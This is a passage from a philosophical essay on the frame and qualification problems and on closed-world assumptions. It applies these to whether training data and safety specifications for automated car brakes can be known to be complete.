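The regress stops if something other than recognition fixes one of the contexts. A chess program never has to work out that it is playing chess, because its designers decided that. Classical AI researchers could therefore hope that the regress would end somewhere in everyday life too. Their critics replied that AI had succeeded only in narrow domains, where people knew all the potentially relevant facts in advance. Premise 2 is also doubtful, because we seem to see the dots and the face together, each helping us to recognize the other.

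On Gryz's account, Dreyfus thought that the frame problem was a pseudoproblem created by a mistaken model of intelligence, and that people rely on skills and on their bodies more than on stored facts, rather than somehow getting through an infinite list. Gryz compares the problem to the phases of Venus, which puzzled astronomers until they stopped putting the Earth at the centre. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, also reports that Dreyfus blamed the problem partly on the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour. McCarthy, however, wrote in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (2006) that the method behind Dreyfus's case against AI, and not just the arguments, had to be wrong.

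Even if Dreyfus is right, his argument shows only that people do not reason from lists. The argument would be just as strong if a complete list of the conditions relevant to driving existed. The fact that good drivers never consult a record therefore does not help an engineer determine whether a training record leaves anything out, although it may matter for how to build the car.

### Whether the philosophers changed the problem

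Lormand reports that two AI researchers, Hayes and Drew McDermott, protested that the philosophers' questions were unconnected to the original frame problem. Hayes wrote that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". In his notes on Dennett, McCarthy proposed keeping the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem, which he considered essentially solved, and using McDermott's term "prediction problem" for the wider one.

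The critics were right that the philosophers had changed the problem, and Dennett admitted it. He apologized for appropriating the term "frame problem" and said he meant what Hayes called "the whole pudding". His reason was that if a solution to the narrow problem just pushes a deeper difficulty somewhere else, the deeper difficulty may deserve the name more. The technical solution Reiter published some years later does this. It assumes that whoever writes the axioms has already listed every cause of change, and making that list remains difficult even if we call it a different problem.

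### Stopping early

Another reply is that people do not solve the philosophers' problem either. Theories of bounded rationality, which go back to the economist Herbert Simon, hold that an agent with limited time and computing power can reasonably stop thinking before it has considered everything, and will sometimes be wrong. In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) give the example of choosing osso bucco for Granny's dinner because she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specializes in it. You have forgotten that she once said good veal was impossible to find. Fodor held that a process is irrational if it ignores available relevant evidence. Sperber and Wilson reply that everyone does this all the time, and that by Fodor's standard we ought to search libraries and other people's memories too.

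They prefer a kind of rationality that considers the effort of thinking as well as its benefits. In their technical sense, information is more relevant the more it changes our beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. "You have won $500" is therefore more relevant than a logically equivalent riddle involving the square root of 2207. The mind divides its attention among several lines of thought at any time, and it can give more effort to those that are producing results and let the others fade. This is their answer to the question of when to stop thinking, which Fodor called "Hamlet's problem". They admit that such a mind would abandon some lines of thought with "great hidden potential".

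Fodor replies to such appeals that we cannot infer from human limits where the search should stop. Chow adds that keeping a search small does not ensure that it finds relevant things, yet people find them surprisingly often. Sperber and Wilson partly explain this success by arguing that evolution and learning have made people notice what tends to matter to them, such as sudden noises, moving objects and their own children.

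This is a plausible account of how people think, but anyone who offers it as a reply to the open-world argument concedes the point, because a reasoner who stops early has not checked that nothing is missing. A reasoner who attends to what usually matters will also tend to miss a condition that matters once in a million journeys. Dennett suggests that people escape many of the consequences by checking their progress as they go, which helps only if they notice the trouble in time.

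### Fridgeons and grue

Fodor also attacked the common sense law of inertia. Many programs follow what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which the program updates the facts that an action changes and leaves the rest alone. The usual justification is that most things do not change when somebody acts. Fodor objected that this depends on what we count as a thing that can change. To make the point, he invented the fridgeon:

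x is a fridgeon at time t if and only if x is a particle at t and Fodor's fridge is on at t.

Fodor calls every particle in the universe a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on. If being a fridgeon counts as a property, switching on the fridge changes an astronomical number of facts. The claim that most things stay unchanged when someone acts is therefore true only if we exclude such properties, and Fodor asked what principle justifies excluding them.

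The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a similar question about induction in 1954. His invented predicate "grue" applies only to green things before a certain time t and only to blue things after it. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first implies that emeralds will be green after t, and the second implies that they will be blue. Goodman's example shows that we must settle which predicates to use before we can generalize from experience, and Fodor's shows that we must do the same before we can assume that things persist.

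Fridgeons make little trouble for the technical solution, because a programmer can describe the effect of the switch in one line:

For every x, Fridgeon(x) if and only if Particle(x) and On(fridge).

The length of Reiter's axiom for a property depends on how many kinds of action can change it, not how many objects change, and very few actions can turn particles into fridgeons. Sperber and Wilson explain that nobody bothers with such concepts because nothing further follows from a particle being a fridgeon, whereas we can infer that refrigerated food will keep longer. Gryz adds that the problem also arises with natural properties. The location of an elementary particle changes all the time, and we ignore it because it is irrelevant to almost everything we do. On this view, Fodor's puzzle is another case of the problem of relevance.

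Neither predicate shows that a list of causes must be incomplete. Fridgeons add to the effects of the fridge, but they add no new cause that could, for instance, stop a car from braking. Grue is a bigger threat to a safety case. If every test so far shows that rain does not disturb a sensor, the results fit "rain is harmless" and also "rain is harmless until next Tuesday". No finite set of results can rule out every rival of this kind. But the same is true of the claim that brake pads will go on producing friction, which we all rely on without hesitation. So grue gives us no more reason to distrust training data than to distrust anything else we have learned from experience.

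### Waismann's open texture

Fodor and Goodman assume that we know what their predicates apply to. Friedrich Waismann, a Vienna Circle philosopher, had questioned this for ordinary words in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the other facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined going next door to check that a cat is there. He sees it and strokes it, but later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Nothing that people have said or done with the word "cat" settles whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

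As Margalit summarizes the reasoning in *Open Texture*, rules could fix the use of an empirical word for every possible situation only if we could imagine all those situations, and we cannot. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. A vague word such as "tall" becomes precise if people agree on a height, but open texture remains after any such agreement, because nobody can foresee what will next raise a doubt about how a word applies. "Mother" seemed clear until medicine made it possible for one woman to produce the egg and another to carry the child.

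Waismann's argument goes further than that of McCarthy's critic, who could always name another obstacle. If Waismann is right, even someone who knows every fact may be unable to finish a list of conditions, because the facts and the words together do not determine what belongs on it. For example, "Stop for pedestrians" may have no settled meaning for a future form of travel that is partly walking and partly riding. Of the arguments considered so far, this one comes closest to showing that such a list cannot be completed even in principle.

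The argument from open texture has limits, however. Waismann claimed that most empirical concepts have open texture. In one of his examples, a newly discovered substance might resemble gold in every chemical test but give off a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers now reply that "gold" refers to whatever has a certain underlying nature, so science can settle the doubtful cases. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this, but they point out that people also classify things for other purposes. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. That distinction matters here because nobody can foresee every case, and this limit on knowledge would remain a problem even if every word had a perfectly sharp meaning.

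Gaps in meaning are also easier to repair than gaps in knowledge. Shapiro and Roberts note that when an unforeseen case turns up, people can decide whether an existing term applies or coin a new one, such as "gestational mother". A carmaker can likewise tell its engineers to treat every doubtful case as a pedestrian, but it cannot make an unknown material show up on the car's sensors by deciding that it will.

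Waismann also wrote that a description is never complete, because we can always add more detail. Neither this nor the Bosch researchers' claim that a road has infinitely many characteristics shows that endlessly many details matter. In 2006 McCarthy agreed that many concepts can be elaborated without end, but he thought that people manage because they work in limited contexts. A child sent to buy a lemon knows enough to tell lemons from the other fruit in that shop. The few features the child knows are enough as long as the shop doesn't start selling something that looks like a lemon but isn't one.

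### Hart and the word "unless"

In *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights* (1949), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that a student who has learned the positive conditions for a contract, such as an offer by one party and its acceptance by another, still does not understand what a contract is. The student must also learn what can follow the word "unless", because a contract that meets all the positive conditions may still fail if one party lied, made threats or was insane. Hart thought that legal concepts of this kind usually cannot be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions, and that people have to explain them partly through an open list of exceptions.

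A lawyer might try to shorten the list of defences by requiring that both parties gave true and free consent. Hart argued that such phrases mostly sum up the defences, so we can understand them only if we know the defences. McCarthy's condition that "nothing prevents the crossing" has the same weakness, because we can understand it only if we know what could prevent the crossing.

Courts can nevertheless apply the law of contract, because they do not ask the claimant to disprove every possible exception. The claimant shows that the positive conditions hold, and the other side must raise and support any defence. If it raises none, the court enforces the contract. This procedure is much like Reiter's default rules, and it works because the court's ruling settles what the parties owe each other. A legislature could close the list by declaring that no other defences count, but it could not close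 the list of things that can sink a boat. Hart's essay therefore shows that people can use concepts with open lists of exceptions and that lawyers have reasons to leave those lists open, but not that every such list must stay open.

### Hempel's provisos

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel argued in *Provisos* (1988) that a similar gap appears when physicists apply their laws, even though the laws are exact. The theory of magnetism leads us to expect that if someone breaks a bar magnet in two and hangs the halves side by side on threads, they will swing into line. A strong draught may prevent this, so the prediction depends on a proviso, which Hempel understood as the assumption that no factors are at work in the case except those already taken into account. It is a completeness assumption for one application of a theory. No one can state it fully in the theory's own terms, because the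 theory of magnetism has no terms for non-magnetic factors such as draughts.

Hempel found provisos in Newton's mechanics as well. To predict the orbits of two stars around each other from their masses, positions and velocities, an astronomer has to assume that no other forces affect them. Hempel concluded that theories do not entail predictions as directly as philosophers had supposed. Nobody could finish writing a law that had to list everything that must be absent.

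John Earman and John Roberts replied in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (1999) that this confuses a theory with its application. Newton's laws hold whatever forces are present, so they need no list of exceptions. The astronomer's equation for the two stars does assume that the total force on each star is the gravitational pull of the other, but that assumption is short and definite, and it belongs to the description of the stars, not to the laws.

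This answers Hempel's worry about the laws, at least in fundamental physics. Like Ginsberg and Smith's constraint about blocked exhausts, the condition "the total force is the pull of the other star" covers disturbances that nobody has thought of. Unlike "nothing goes wrong", it can be tested, because an extra force would change the orbits. Earman and Roberts therefore show that a condition need not be endlessly long even if there is no limit to the things that could violate it.

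They do not make the condition any easier to verify. Astronomers can check that no noticeable extra force has acted on the two stars so far, but, as with McCarthy's model of the solar system, they cannot work out from Newton's laws alone whether another body is on its way.

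## Whether results about logic apply to training data

Reiter's databases, McCarthy's rules and the physicists' laws all consist of sentences, while a brake's training data consists of labelled recordings. Safety engineers still use the logicians' term when they call the road an "open world". If they mean what Reiter meant by it, his results should apply directly to their problem. Otherwise, each result needs a new argument.

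### How "closed world" reached machine learning

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) complained that computer vision's photograph collections, which were meant to represent the visual world, had become "closed worlds unto themselves". They trained a program to tell which of twelve well-known collections a photograph came from, and it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The collections differed in what they tended to include. For instance, side views of cars were especially common in one, and racing cars in another.

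In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues formally defined open-set recognition, in which a system may be shown objects from classes that were not in its training data and must be able to reject them. In closed-set recognition, every class that appears in testing also appeared in training. The term "open set" was already used in face recognition, for tasks in which some people in new photographs are missing from the gallery of known faces. Scheirer and colleagues contrasted their approach with systems that make "closed world assumptions", a phrase they did not define. None of their 56 references is to work by Reiter or McCarthy.

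*Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) added learning over time. Its system labels an object as unknown if it fits no known class. People then name the new classes among the collected unknowns, and the system learns them without retraining from scratch.

The term "open world" has a broader use in driving safety. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) use it to mean the complex and changing environment in which automated cars operate. They work at Bosch, like Poddey and colleagues, and consider it practically impossible to determine all the relevant properties of that environment.

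*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), a presidential address to an association of AI researchers, links more explicitly to the older debates. Dietterich discusses self-driving cars among other dangerous applications and argues that no AI system can have a complete model of the world. His first reason is the qualification problem, which he illustrates with the potato in the tailpipe. He credits the problem to AI researchers of "long ago" without naming McCarthy, and he treats it as settled that nobody can list every precondition of an action, although McCarthy gave examples but no proof. His second reason is that a more complex model needs more training data, so engineers should leave some things out on purpose. A later talk, *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024), begins its history of the subject with an address that Eric Horvitz gave in 2008, 31 years after Reiter's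 report.

The shared phrase and the shared potato example are evidence of common ideas, but they do not show that those ideas passed from Reiter or McCarthy to the engineers of automated cars.

### A classifier with ten classes

The phrase changed meaning between logic and machine learning. Reiter's rule concerns facts missing from a database, whereas the closed-set assumption in machine learning concerns the cases a system will meet. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, defines it as the assumption that the data contains a fixed set of classes, or a distribution of values, and that no others exist. For example, training a model on cats and dogs implicitly assumes that the world contains only cats and dogs.

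| | Meaning of "closed world" | Treatment of what the record omits | Meaning of "open world" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | Basic facts that do not follow from the database are false | The answer is "no" | The answer is "unknown" |
| Object recognition | Every object belongs to a training class | The object gets a known label | The system must be able to reject the object |

Researchers still use the logical meaning, even within machine learning. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) uses it, as does *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), which tests language models on puzzles where the facts and rules stay the same but the closure assumption changes.

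To see how different the other meaning is, suppose that a carmaker trains a classifier to sort road objects into ten classes, including pedestrians, cyclists and cars. Bendale and Boult discuss a kind of classifier that turns each photograph x into a list of numbers and measures its distance d(x, k) from the average of each class k. It gives class c the probability

p(c | x) = exp(−½ d(x, c)) / Σₖ exp(−½ d(x, k))

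The sum runs over the ten known classes, so their probabilities always add to one and leave nothing for an eleventh. If a photograph is at distance 2 from the average cyclist and 6 from each of the other averages, the formula gives "cyclist" a probability of about 45% and every other class about 6%.

Another photograph shows a deer on the road. It is at distance 102 from the average cyclist and 106 from each of the other averages, so it resembles nothing in the training data. But the classifier labels the deer a cyclist, with exactly the same probabilities as for the first photograph, because only the differences between the distances affect the result.

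Written as a sentence, the classifier's assumption is:

For every x, C₁(x) or C₂(x) or … or C₁₀(x),

where C₁ to C₁₀ are the ten classes. This is more like domain closure than like Reiter's closed-world assumption, which would handle the deer better. No entry implies that the deer is a cyclist, a car or anything else on the list, so Reiter's rule would conclude that it belongs to none of the ten classes. Anyone who made both assumptions would get a contradiction, as with "P(a) or P(b)".

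"Unknown" also means different things in logic and in open-set recognition. In logic, it means that the facts do not settle the question, so the deer might be a cyclist. When an open-set recognizer labels the deer "unknown", it means that the deer does not belong to any of the ten known classes, including cyclists.

A wrong label does not always cause harm. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a system that mistakes an unfamiliar road sign for another sign that also requires it to stop. They also mention electric scooters, which nobody foresaw and many datasets lack, so a detector would generally classify the riders as pedestrians. This label might be enough to make a car brake, but it could cause errors in software that predicts where the rider will be in two seconds.

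Scheirer and colleagues trace such errors to "open space", the region of possible inputs far from any training example. A simple linear classifier divides the inputs with a plane and labels everything on one side "dog", which can include a raccoon unlike any dog in the training data. They define open-space risk as the fraction of the "dog" region that lies in open space, and they reduce it by adding a second, parallel plane and counting only inputs between the two as dogs. In their most open test, this produced 8,129 fewer false positives than the ordinary linear classifier.

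Bendale and Boult proved that a cutoff can reduce open-space risk to any desired level if the classifier's score falls with distance from the known examples. But they warn that at the cutoff for zero risk, the classifier may recognize few or no new examples of the classes it knows. A brake that used the zero-risk cutoff would reject the deer and perhaps most pedestrians too.

Open-set research makes the deer less of a problem, but it does not show that a list of classes is complete. Researchers test these systems on classes that they know about and have kept out of the training data. Scheirer and colleagues measure how open a test is with this formula:

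openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

If a system is trained on ten classes, has to identify those same ten and is tested on thirty, openness is about 29%. This calculation requires the number of testing classes, which an experimenter can count, but nobody can count all the classes that could appear on a public road.

### The same recordings in two worlds

The brake's written list did not entail that it was complete, and something similar is true of recordings. Suppose a carmaker has a million labelled recordings of people at night, none of them wearing reflective strips. Strips might look much like pale cloth to the brake's camera and make no difference, or they might shine so brightly that the camera picks up separate bars of light instead of a person. The recordings and labels could be identical in both cases, and so could the software trained on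 them. Yet the brake may work for a worker in strips in the first case and fail in the second.

One evening of filming people in strips might show what effect the strips have, but another million recordings without strips would not. The argument therefore shows only that recordings cannot settle the effect of a condition that never varied in them, not that the effect is unknowable. Engineers can vary any condition they think of, and they may by luck record variation in conditions they did not think of.

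Learning theory, unlike database theory, offers a reply that doesn't require a list of relevant conditions. If future scenes come independently from the same distribution as a sufficiently large sample, the error rate on the sample is a good guide to the future error rate. But Burton and Herd (2023) point out in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* that practical applications often fail to meet these requirements. Assuming that the distribution stays the same is also a form of closed-world assumption, and it does not follow from the recordings.

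Even when the assumption holds, a sample can easily miss rare conditions. If strips appear in one drive in a million, a random sample of 100,000 drives has about a 90% chance of containing none. Because the strips are so rare, the estimated error rate may still be accurate for driving as a whole, but an engineer can learn almost nothing from it about the danger to a worker who wears strips every night.

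### What recordings have that a database lacks

One objection to the comparison is that training data also records what made no difference. Reiter's school database contained only positive entries, but a driving dataset contains empty roads as well as pedestrians. It may also show people in red, blue and green coats who all require the same response, which is evidence that coat colour is irrelevant. A list of relevant conditions could not provide that evidence.

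This objection is correct about the proof that positive facts entail no negative ones, because that proof does not apply to recordings. The argument from two worlds still applies, because it relies only on a condition that never varied. Evidence that a condition is irrelevant may also hold only in the recorded circumstances, since the effect of clothing on the Honda's brake depended on the light.

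Negative examples are also a small sample of everything an object is not. Torralba and Efros trained detectors for cars and people, each on a single collection of photographs, with 100 positive and 1,000 negative examples. They tested each detector on positive examples from its own collection and negative examples from six collections. For three of the collections, the detectors performed about 20% worse than they did with negatives from their own collection. They had learned to tell cars from the other things in one collection, and they mistook some things in the others for cars.

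Another objection is that a trained model generalizes, whereas a table of entries does not. A timetable that lists flights on Monday and Wednesday gives no reason to expect one on Tuesday, but a detector trained on pedestrians at 10 and 20 lux will usually recognize one at 15 lux. A finite training set can therefore lead to correct responses in an unlimited number of unrecorded cases, much as Ginsberg and Smith's single constraint about blocked exhausts covers countless obstacles.

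This defeats any version of the open-world argument that treats each missing input as a gap, but gaps between recorded conditions can still be dangerous. For the Honda and white clothing, a straight line between the results on the unlit road and at 20 lux predicts a 31% speed reduction at 10 lux, but the actual reduction was 95%. The brake did better than predicted in that case, but someone who had seen only the results on the unlit road and at 10 lux would have expected it to do at least as well at 20 lux, and it did much worse.

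Models also generalize less reliably to situations that the recordings do not cover. Two models can give the same answers on every recording and different answers elsewhere, so a carmaker cannot tell from the recordings alone which one it has built. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, report that vision models can be surprisingly sensitive to irrelevant features in real-world use. A model may handle reflective strips correctly without having been trained on them, but its makers cannot infer this from its success on other clothing.

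The most basic objection is that a dataset is not a set of sentences. A photograph is neither true nor false, so it cannot entail anything. It also contains details that nobody has named. Engineers writing a list can include only what they have words for, but a camera may record reflective strips before anyone thinks to label them, and training may adjust the software to them. Abrecht and colleagues recommend recording in varied real conditions rather than on test tracks, partly to collect such unspecified details.

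This makes unnamed conditions less of a problem than they were for Reiter's databases, but the argument still stands because it doesn't need entailment. We can ask whether two different worlds could have produced the same recordings, instead of whether the same sentences are true in two situations. The case of the strips shows that two different worlds could.

Doing without sentences also has disadvantages. A critic can read McCarthy's rule about the boat and notice that it omits the oars, but it is much harder to notice what is missing from a million recordings. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that a specification is valuable for safety because it covers a potentially infinite set of cases, whereas a trained model is correct by construction only for its training set, within the limits of the model and the learning method. *Engineering problems in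 machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) states that the preconditions for using a model are implicit in its training data and not written down anywhere.

### The specification paradox

Engineers therefore need some written conditions as well as the recordings, but they often choose machine learning because they cannot write them. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) finds this conflict in the main safety standard for car electronics, which assumes that developers specify each component completely. Nobody has a complete rule for recognizing a pedestrian, but a partial rule can still help, for example by rejecting any supposed pedestrian more than nine feet tall.

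Burton (2023), in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, calls this difficulty the "specification paradox". Engineers who use representative data to teach a system behaviour they cannot specify must still define the conditions under which it is safe. If the data they use to define those conditions comes from the same distribution, the same omission can affect both training and testing. For example, if the carmaker sets aside a tenth of its strip-free recordings as a test, the brake can pass without encountering strips.

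Kuwajima and colleagues at the car-parts maker DENSO propose specifying the test data first and treating it as the statement of requirements. In their example, 40% of the test data shows fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, and each combination has its own accuracy targets. This prevents the training data from determining the test, but somebody still has to choose the categories, and these four leave out clothing. They say that engineers still need methods for defining when test data is complete, and they cite a catalogue of 1,469 hazards for computer vision that was compiled by hand.

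The paradox is not a contradiction, because people can often state what a system must achieve without being able to state how. Nobody can write the rule that turns pixels into "pedestrian", but anyone can see whether a car has hit a mannequin. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, separates the required result from the conditions in which it is required:

For every input i, if A(i), then G(i, M(i)).

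M(i) is the system's output for the input i, G is the guarantee the output must meet, and A is the set of assumptions about the surroundings and the rest of the car. For a pedestrian detector, G might limit the number of consecutive images in which the detector misses a person at a given distance. Engineers still have to decide what counts as a pedestrian and how much of the person must be visible, but they do not have to specify the correct output for every image.

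The assumptions in A have the same role as the preconditions in Reiter's axiom for possible actions. If A doesn't mention reflective strips, the guarantee covers people who wear them, and the brake may fail to meet it. If the engineers add "nobody wears reflective strips", the formula may be true of the brake, but the guarantee no longer covers a worker who wears them. If they add "nothing interferes with detection", the formula becomes as uninformative as McCarthy's condition that nothing prevents the crossing. Burton says engineers need further arguments to show that the assumptions are valid and remain valid in use.

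*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes a "specification bottleneck". It proposes that large general-purpose AI models suggest requirements, which engineers test using formal consistency checks, evidence and human review. Such a model might suggest reflective strips before anyone is hurt. If it does not, the consistency check will not reveal the omission, and a reviewer or a road test will have to find it.

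## When a list can be known to be complete

A reviewer who searches a safety case for missing conditions has to decide when to stop. This is easy for some lists, such as the days of the week, which are known to number seven. Safety engineers disagree about why road conditions are different. According to *SCOUT* (2025), which proposes a tool for checking how well driving data covers the road, it is usually impractical to expose a system to every unsafe event. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) gives a stronger reason, that traffic varies in infinitely many ways. Others blame the labels used to describe traffic. The remedy depends on the explanation, since more computing power would help if the only problem were the list's size, while a vocabulary problem would call for better labels.

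### Size and infinity

A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with 8 bits for each of three colours, has 2 to the power of 49,766,400 possible values, or about 10 to the power of 15 million. That is far too many to write out, but we can describe them all in one sentence by saying that each pixel has three whole numbers from 0 to 255. A short program could in principle print them in order, and we can tell before it starts that it would miss none. Engineers can therefore know that a description covers every image, even though there are too many images to test a brake on each one.

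Infinity is no obstacle either. Let N(x) mean "x is a natural number", and take two facts:

N(0).
For every x, if N(x), then N(x + 1).

These facts require 0, 1, 2 and so on to be natural numbers, but they do not exclude anything else. They would still be true if the Moon and everything reached by adding one to it were natural numbers too. McCarthy observed that circumscription closes the list. Applied to N, his formula gives:

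Φ(0) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → Φ(x + 1)) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → N(x)) → ∀x (N(x) → Φ(x))

Now choose any property Ψ and let Φ(x) be "N(x) and Ψ(x)". The third condition is then automatically true, and the two facts about N simplify the others. What remains is the principle of induction that mathematicians use every day:

Ψ(0) ∧ ∀x (N(x) ∧ Ψ(x) → Ψ(x + 1)) → ∀x (N(x) → Ψ(x))

If 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever a natural number n does, then every natural number has it. For example, 0 is even, and adding 1 to a number that is even or odd gives another such number, so every natural number is even or odd. The proof covers infinitely many cases without anyone having to inspect them one by one.

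McCarthy noted that circumscription supplies an axiom for the natural numbers but only a conjecture elsewhere. The formula has the same form in both cases, but its conclusion is true of the natural numbers by definition, because mathematicians use the term for whatever can be reached from 0 by repeatedly adding one. McCarthy's 1977 paper applies the same method to three objects with a property and some ways of generating more. The result there is "only a conjecture", because another object might have the property without being generated in any of these ways. In the same way, reflective strips belong on the brake's list of rain, darkness and cyclists but are missing from it.

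Even for numbers, the result depends slightly on what the language can express. The formula excludes a stray object only if some expressible condition holds of 0, carries over from each number to the next, and fails for the stray. In first-order logic, the ordinary logic used so far, there are always situations in which some strays remain. McCarthy also gave a version in second-order logic, which covers all properties, including those the language cannot express, and so excludes every stray.

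### Conditions without a word

Even if a carmaker had a list of every possible camera image, it could not write the right action beside each one. Fresh snow can look the same on a dry road as on an icy one, and a car needs to brake earlier on ice. McCarthy wrote in 1977 that people treat a three-dimensional object as distinct from its appearances. Likewise, a list of everything a camera can register leaves out some things that matter to the car. The carmaker could have the car treat all snow as if it hid ice, or add a sensor that measures wheel slip. But the cautious rule requires somebody to have thought of ice, and two roads can still differ in a way that none of the sensors registers.

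A list of conditions therefore has to describe the road as well as the images, which requires words. With a fixed vocabulary, the list is finite. A predicate with k places yields nᵏ basic facts when there are n names, so thirty one-place predicates and ten names yield 300. This assumes domain closure, that the named things are all there are. An engineer could go through all 300 facts in an afternoon, but if none of the predicates means "reflective", the missing condition is not among them, and nobody can write it down without adding a predicate.

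Gaps of this kind can be large. Razniewski and colleagues report a comparison between DBpedia, a knowledge base built from Wikipedia, and statements that a program extracted from the text of the English Wikipedia. DBpedia's vocabulary could fully express 29% of the statements and partly express another 29%, but it could not express the remaining 42%. Adding more entries under the existing predicates would not have closed this gap, and comparing entries with one another would not have revealed it. If a knowledge base has no predicate for what people are known for, every scientist's entry lacks that information, so Einstein's entry would not look incomplete beside the others.

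Driving data can also look complete because the categories are too coarse. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) points out that a database can easily get a perfect coverage score if its only categories are "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road". Finer categories would make the score more informative, but it would still only measure coverage of those categories. *scenario.center* (2024), which describes how to build such a database, treats the completeness of the categories and the coverage of real traffic as separate measures of quality.

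Vocabulary explains why some omissions are hard to notice, but it does not fully explain why the list cannot be finished, because people can easily add words. Adding "other" makes any set of categories exhaustive, though it gives a test engineer nothing definite to test. A few general terms may also cover many unnamed obstacles, as the constraint about blocked exhausts did. But no one can tell when the words are sufficient, and a list can be incomplete even when every word is available, as when a school's secretary forgets to record that a teaches B.

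### Russell's further fact

In *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, a series of lectures from 1918, the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked his audience to suppose that somebody had chronicled every particular fact in the universe. The description would still be incomplete, he said, without the statement "These that I have chronicled are all the particular facts there are." Russell considered this a further fact about the world.

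In a later lecture in *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, Russell applied the idea to what textbooks called complete induction, which means proving a general statement by checking every case. (This differs from mathematical induction.) Checking that A is mortal, that B is mortal, and so on to the last man does not prove that all men are mortal "unless you know when you have finished". The argument also needs the premise that all men are on the list. That premise is itself a general statement, of the same kind as the one that the brake's record did not entail.

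Russell also argued that if we can infer general statements only with the help of other general statements, and we know some of them, then we must know at least one without having inferred it. He thought that many of the general statements people rely on in practice are doubtful. Someone who counts the people in a room assumes that they are all visible, but there may be people under the tables. Census takers assume that a careful search has missed nobody. Russell held that no observation could prove this, because proving it would require seeing what, by hypothesis, nobody sees. Such an assumption has to be accepted "on its own evidence".

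This is right about proof, but it makes the assumption sound more arbitrary than it is. The person counting can look under the tables. The count then depends on the assumption that there is nowhere else to hide and that nobody slipped in or out during the search, which is much safer, and locking the door makes it safer still. Russell's argument applies to every general statement about the world, so, like the puzzle about "grue", it gives no special reason to distrust a list of road conditions. Whether people can reasonably trust a list depends on how good a premise they can find for treating it as complete.

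This also explains why a list's length is a misleading guide to whether we can know it is complete. We can know that the infinite list of natural numbers is complete and still doubt a list of thirty people in a room.

### Directories and catalogues

A directory listing is an unusually good example of a list that can be known to be complete. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a planning program for a "softbot", a software robot that carries out tasks on a UNIX computer. The UNIX command "ls -a" lists every file in a directory, so after running it, the softbot can conclude that any file missing from the output is missing from the directory. Golden and colleagues insist that this is not a closed-world assumption, because the softbot has taken an action that provides the information.

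The softbot stores basic facts in one database and keeps a second database of statements about where the first is complete. These have the form LCW(Φ), for "local closed world", where Φ is an expression with gaps, such as "file f is in the directory /tex". LCW(Φ) means that, however we fill the gaps with names, if the resulting sentence is true in the world, then the first database contains it. To answer whether a basic fact is true, the softbot proceeds as follows:

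1. If the first database gives the fact's truth value, report it.
2. If not, check whether the second database entails that the first is complete for facts of this kind. If it does, answer "false".
3. Otherwise, answer "unknown".

The softbot's information can become incomplete again. Suppose the softbot has the length of every file in a directory. If it compresses a file, that file's length becomes unknown, and if it moves in a new file, the new file's length may be unknown too. Measuring the file makes the information complete again. If the softbot moves a file out, its information stays complete because it still has the lengths of the remaining files. Deleting every file gives the softbot complete information about the directory's contents, even if it had no information about them before.

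The premise is so reliable because a file is in a directory only if the directory has an entry for it, and the command reads all the entries. A person missing from a census, by contrast, may well live in the area it covered. The softbot's information can still go out of date, so Golden and colleagues assume that no hidden outside event makes it wrong while the softbot is planning and acting. In practice, they give the softbot's beliefs expiry times.

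Databases can carry similar statements about things outside a computer. Motro's *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing* (1986) describes a music database with one table of recordings and another of composers. The recordings table might cover the whole catalogue of available recordings, but the composers table could not include every composer who ever lived, because many were unknown outside their own small circles. If the composers table is meant to include only those whose work the Los Angeles Philharmonic performed this season, though, it may well be complete, because the orchestra knows what it has played.

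Motro's method adds a note to each answer about its completeness. The database's owner adds special rows to record, for instance, that the database contains every recording on the CBS label. When someone asks for recordings of Beethoven, the database applies the same operations to these rows as to the data. In Motro's example, the answer contains one recording on CBS and one on another label, with a note that it is complete for CBS only. The note is correct if the owner's statement was correct, but the method cannot check the owner's statement. *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* groups Motro's work with that of Etzioni, Golden and Weld as "local" forms of the closed-world assumption.

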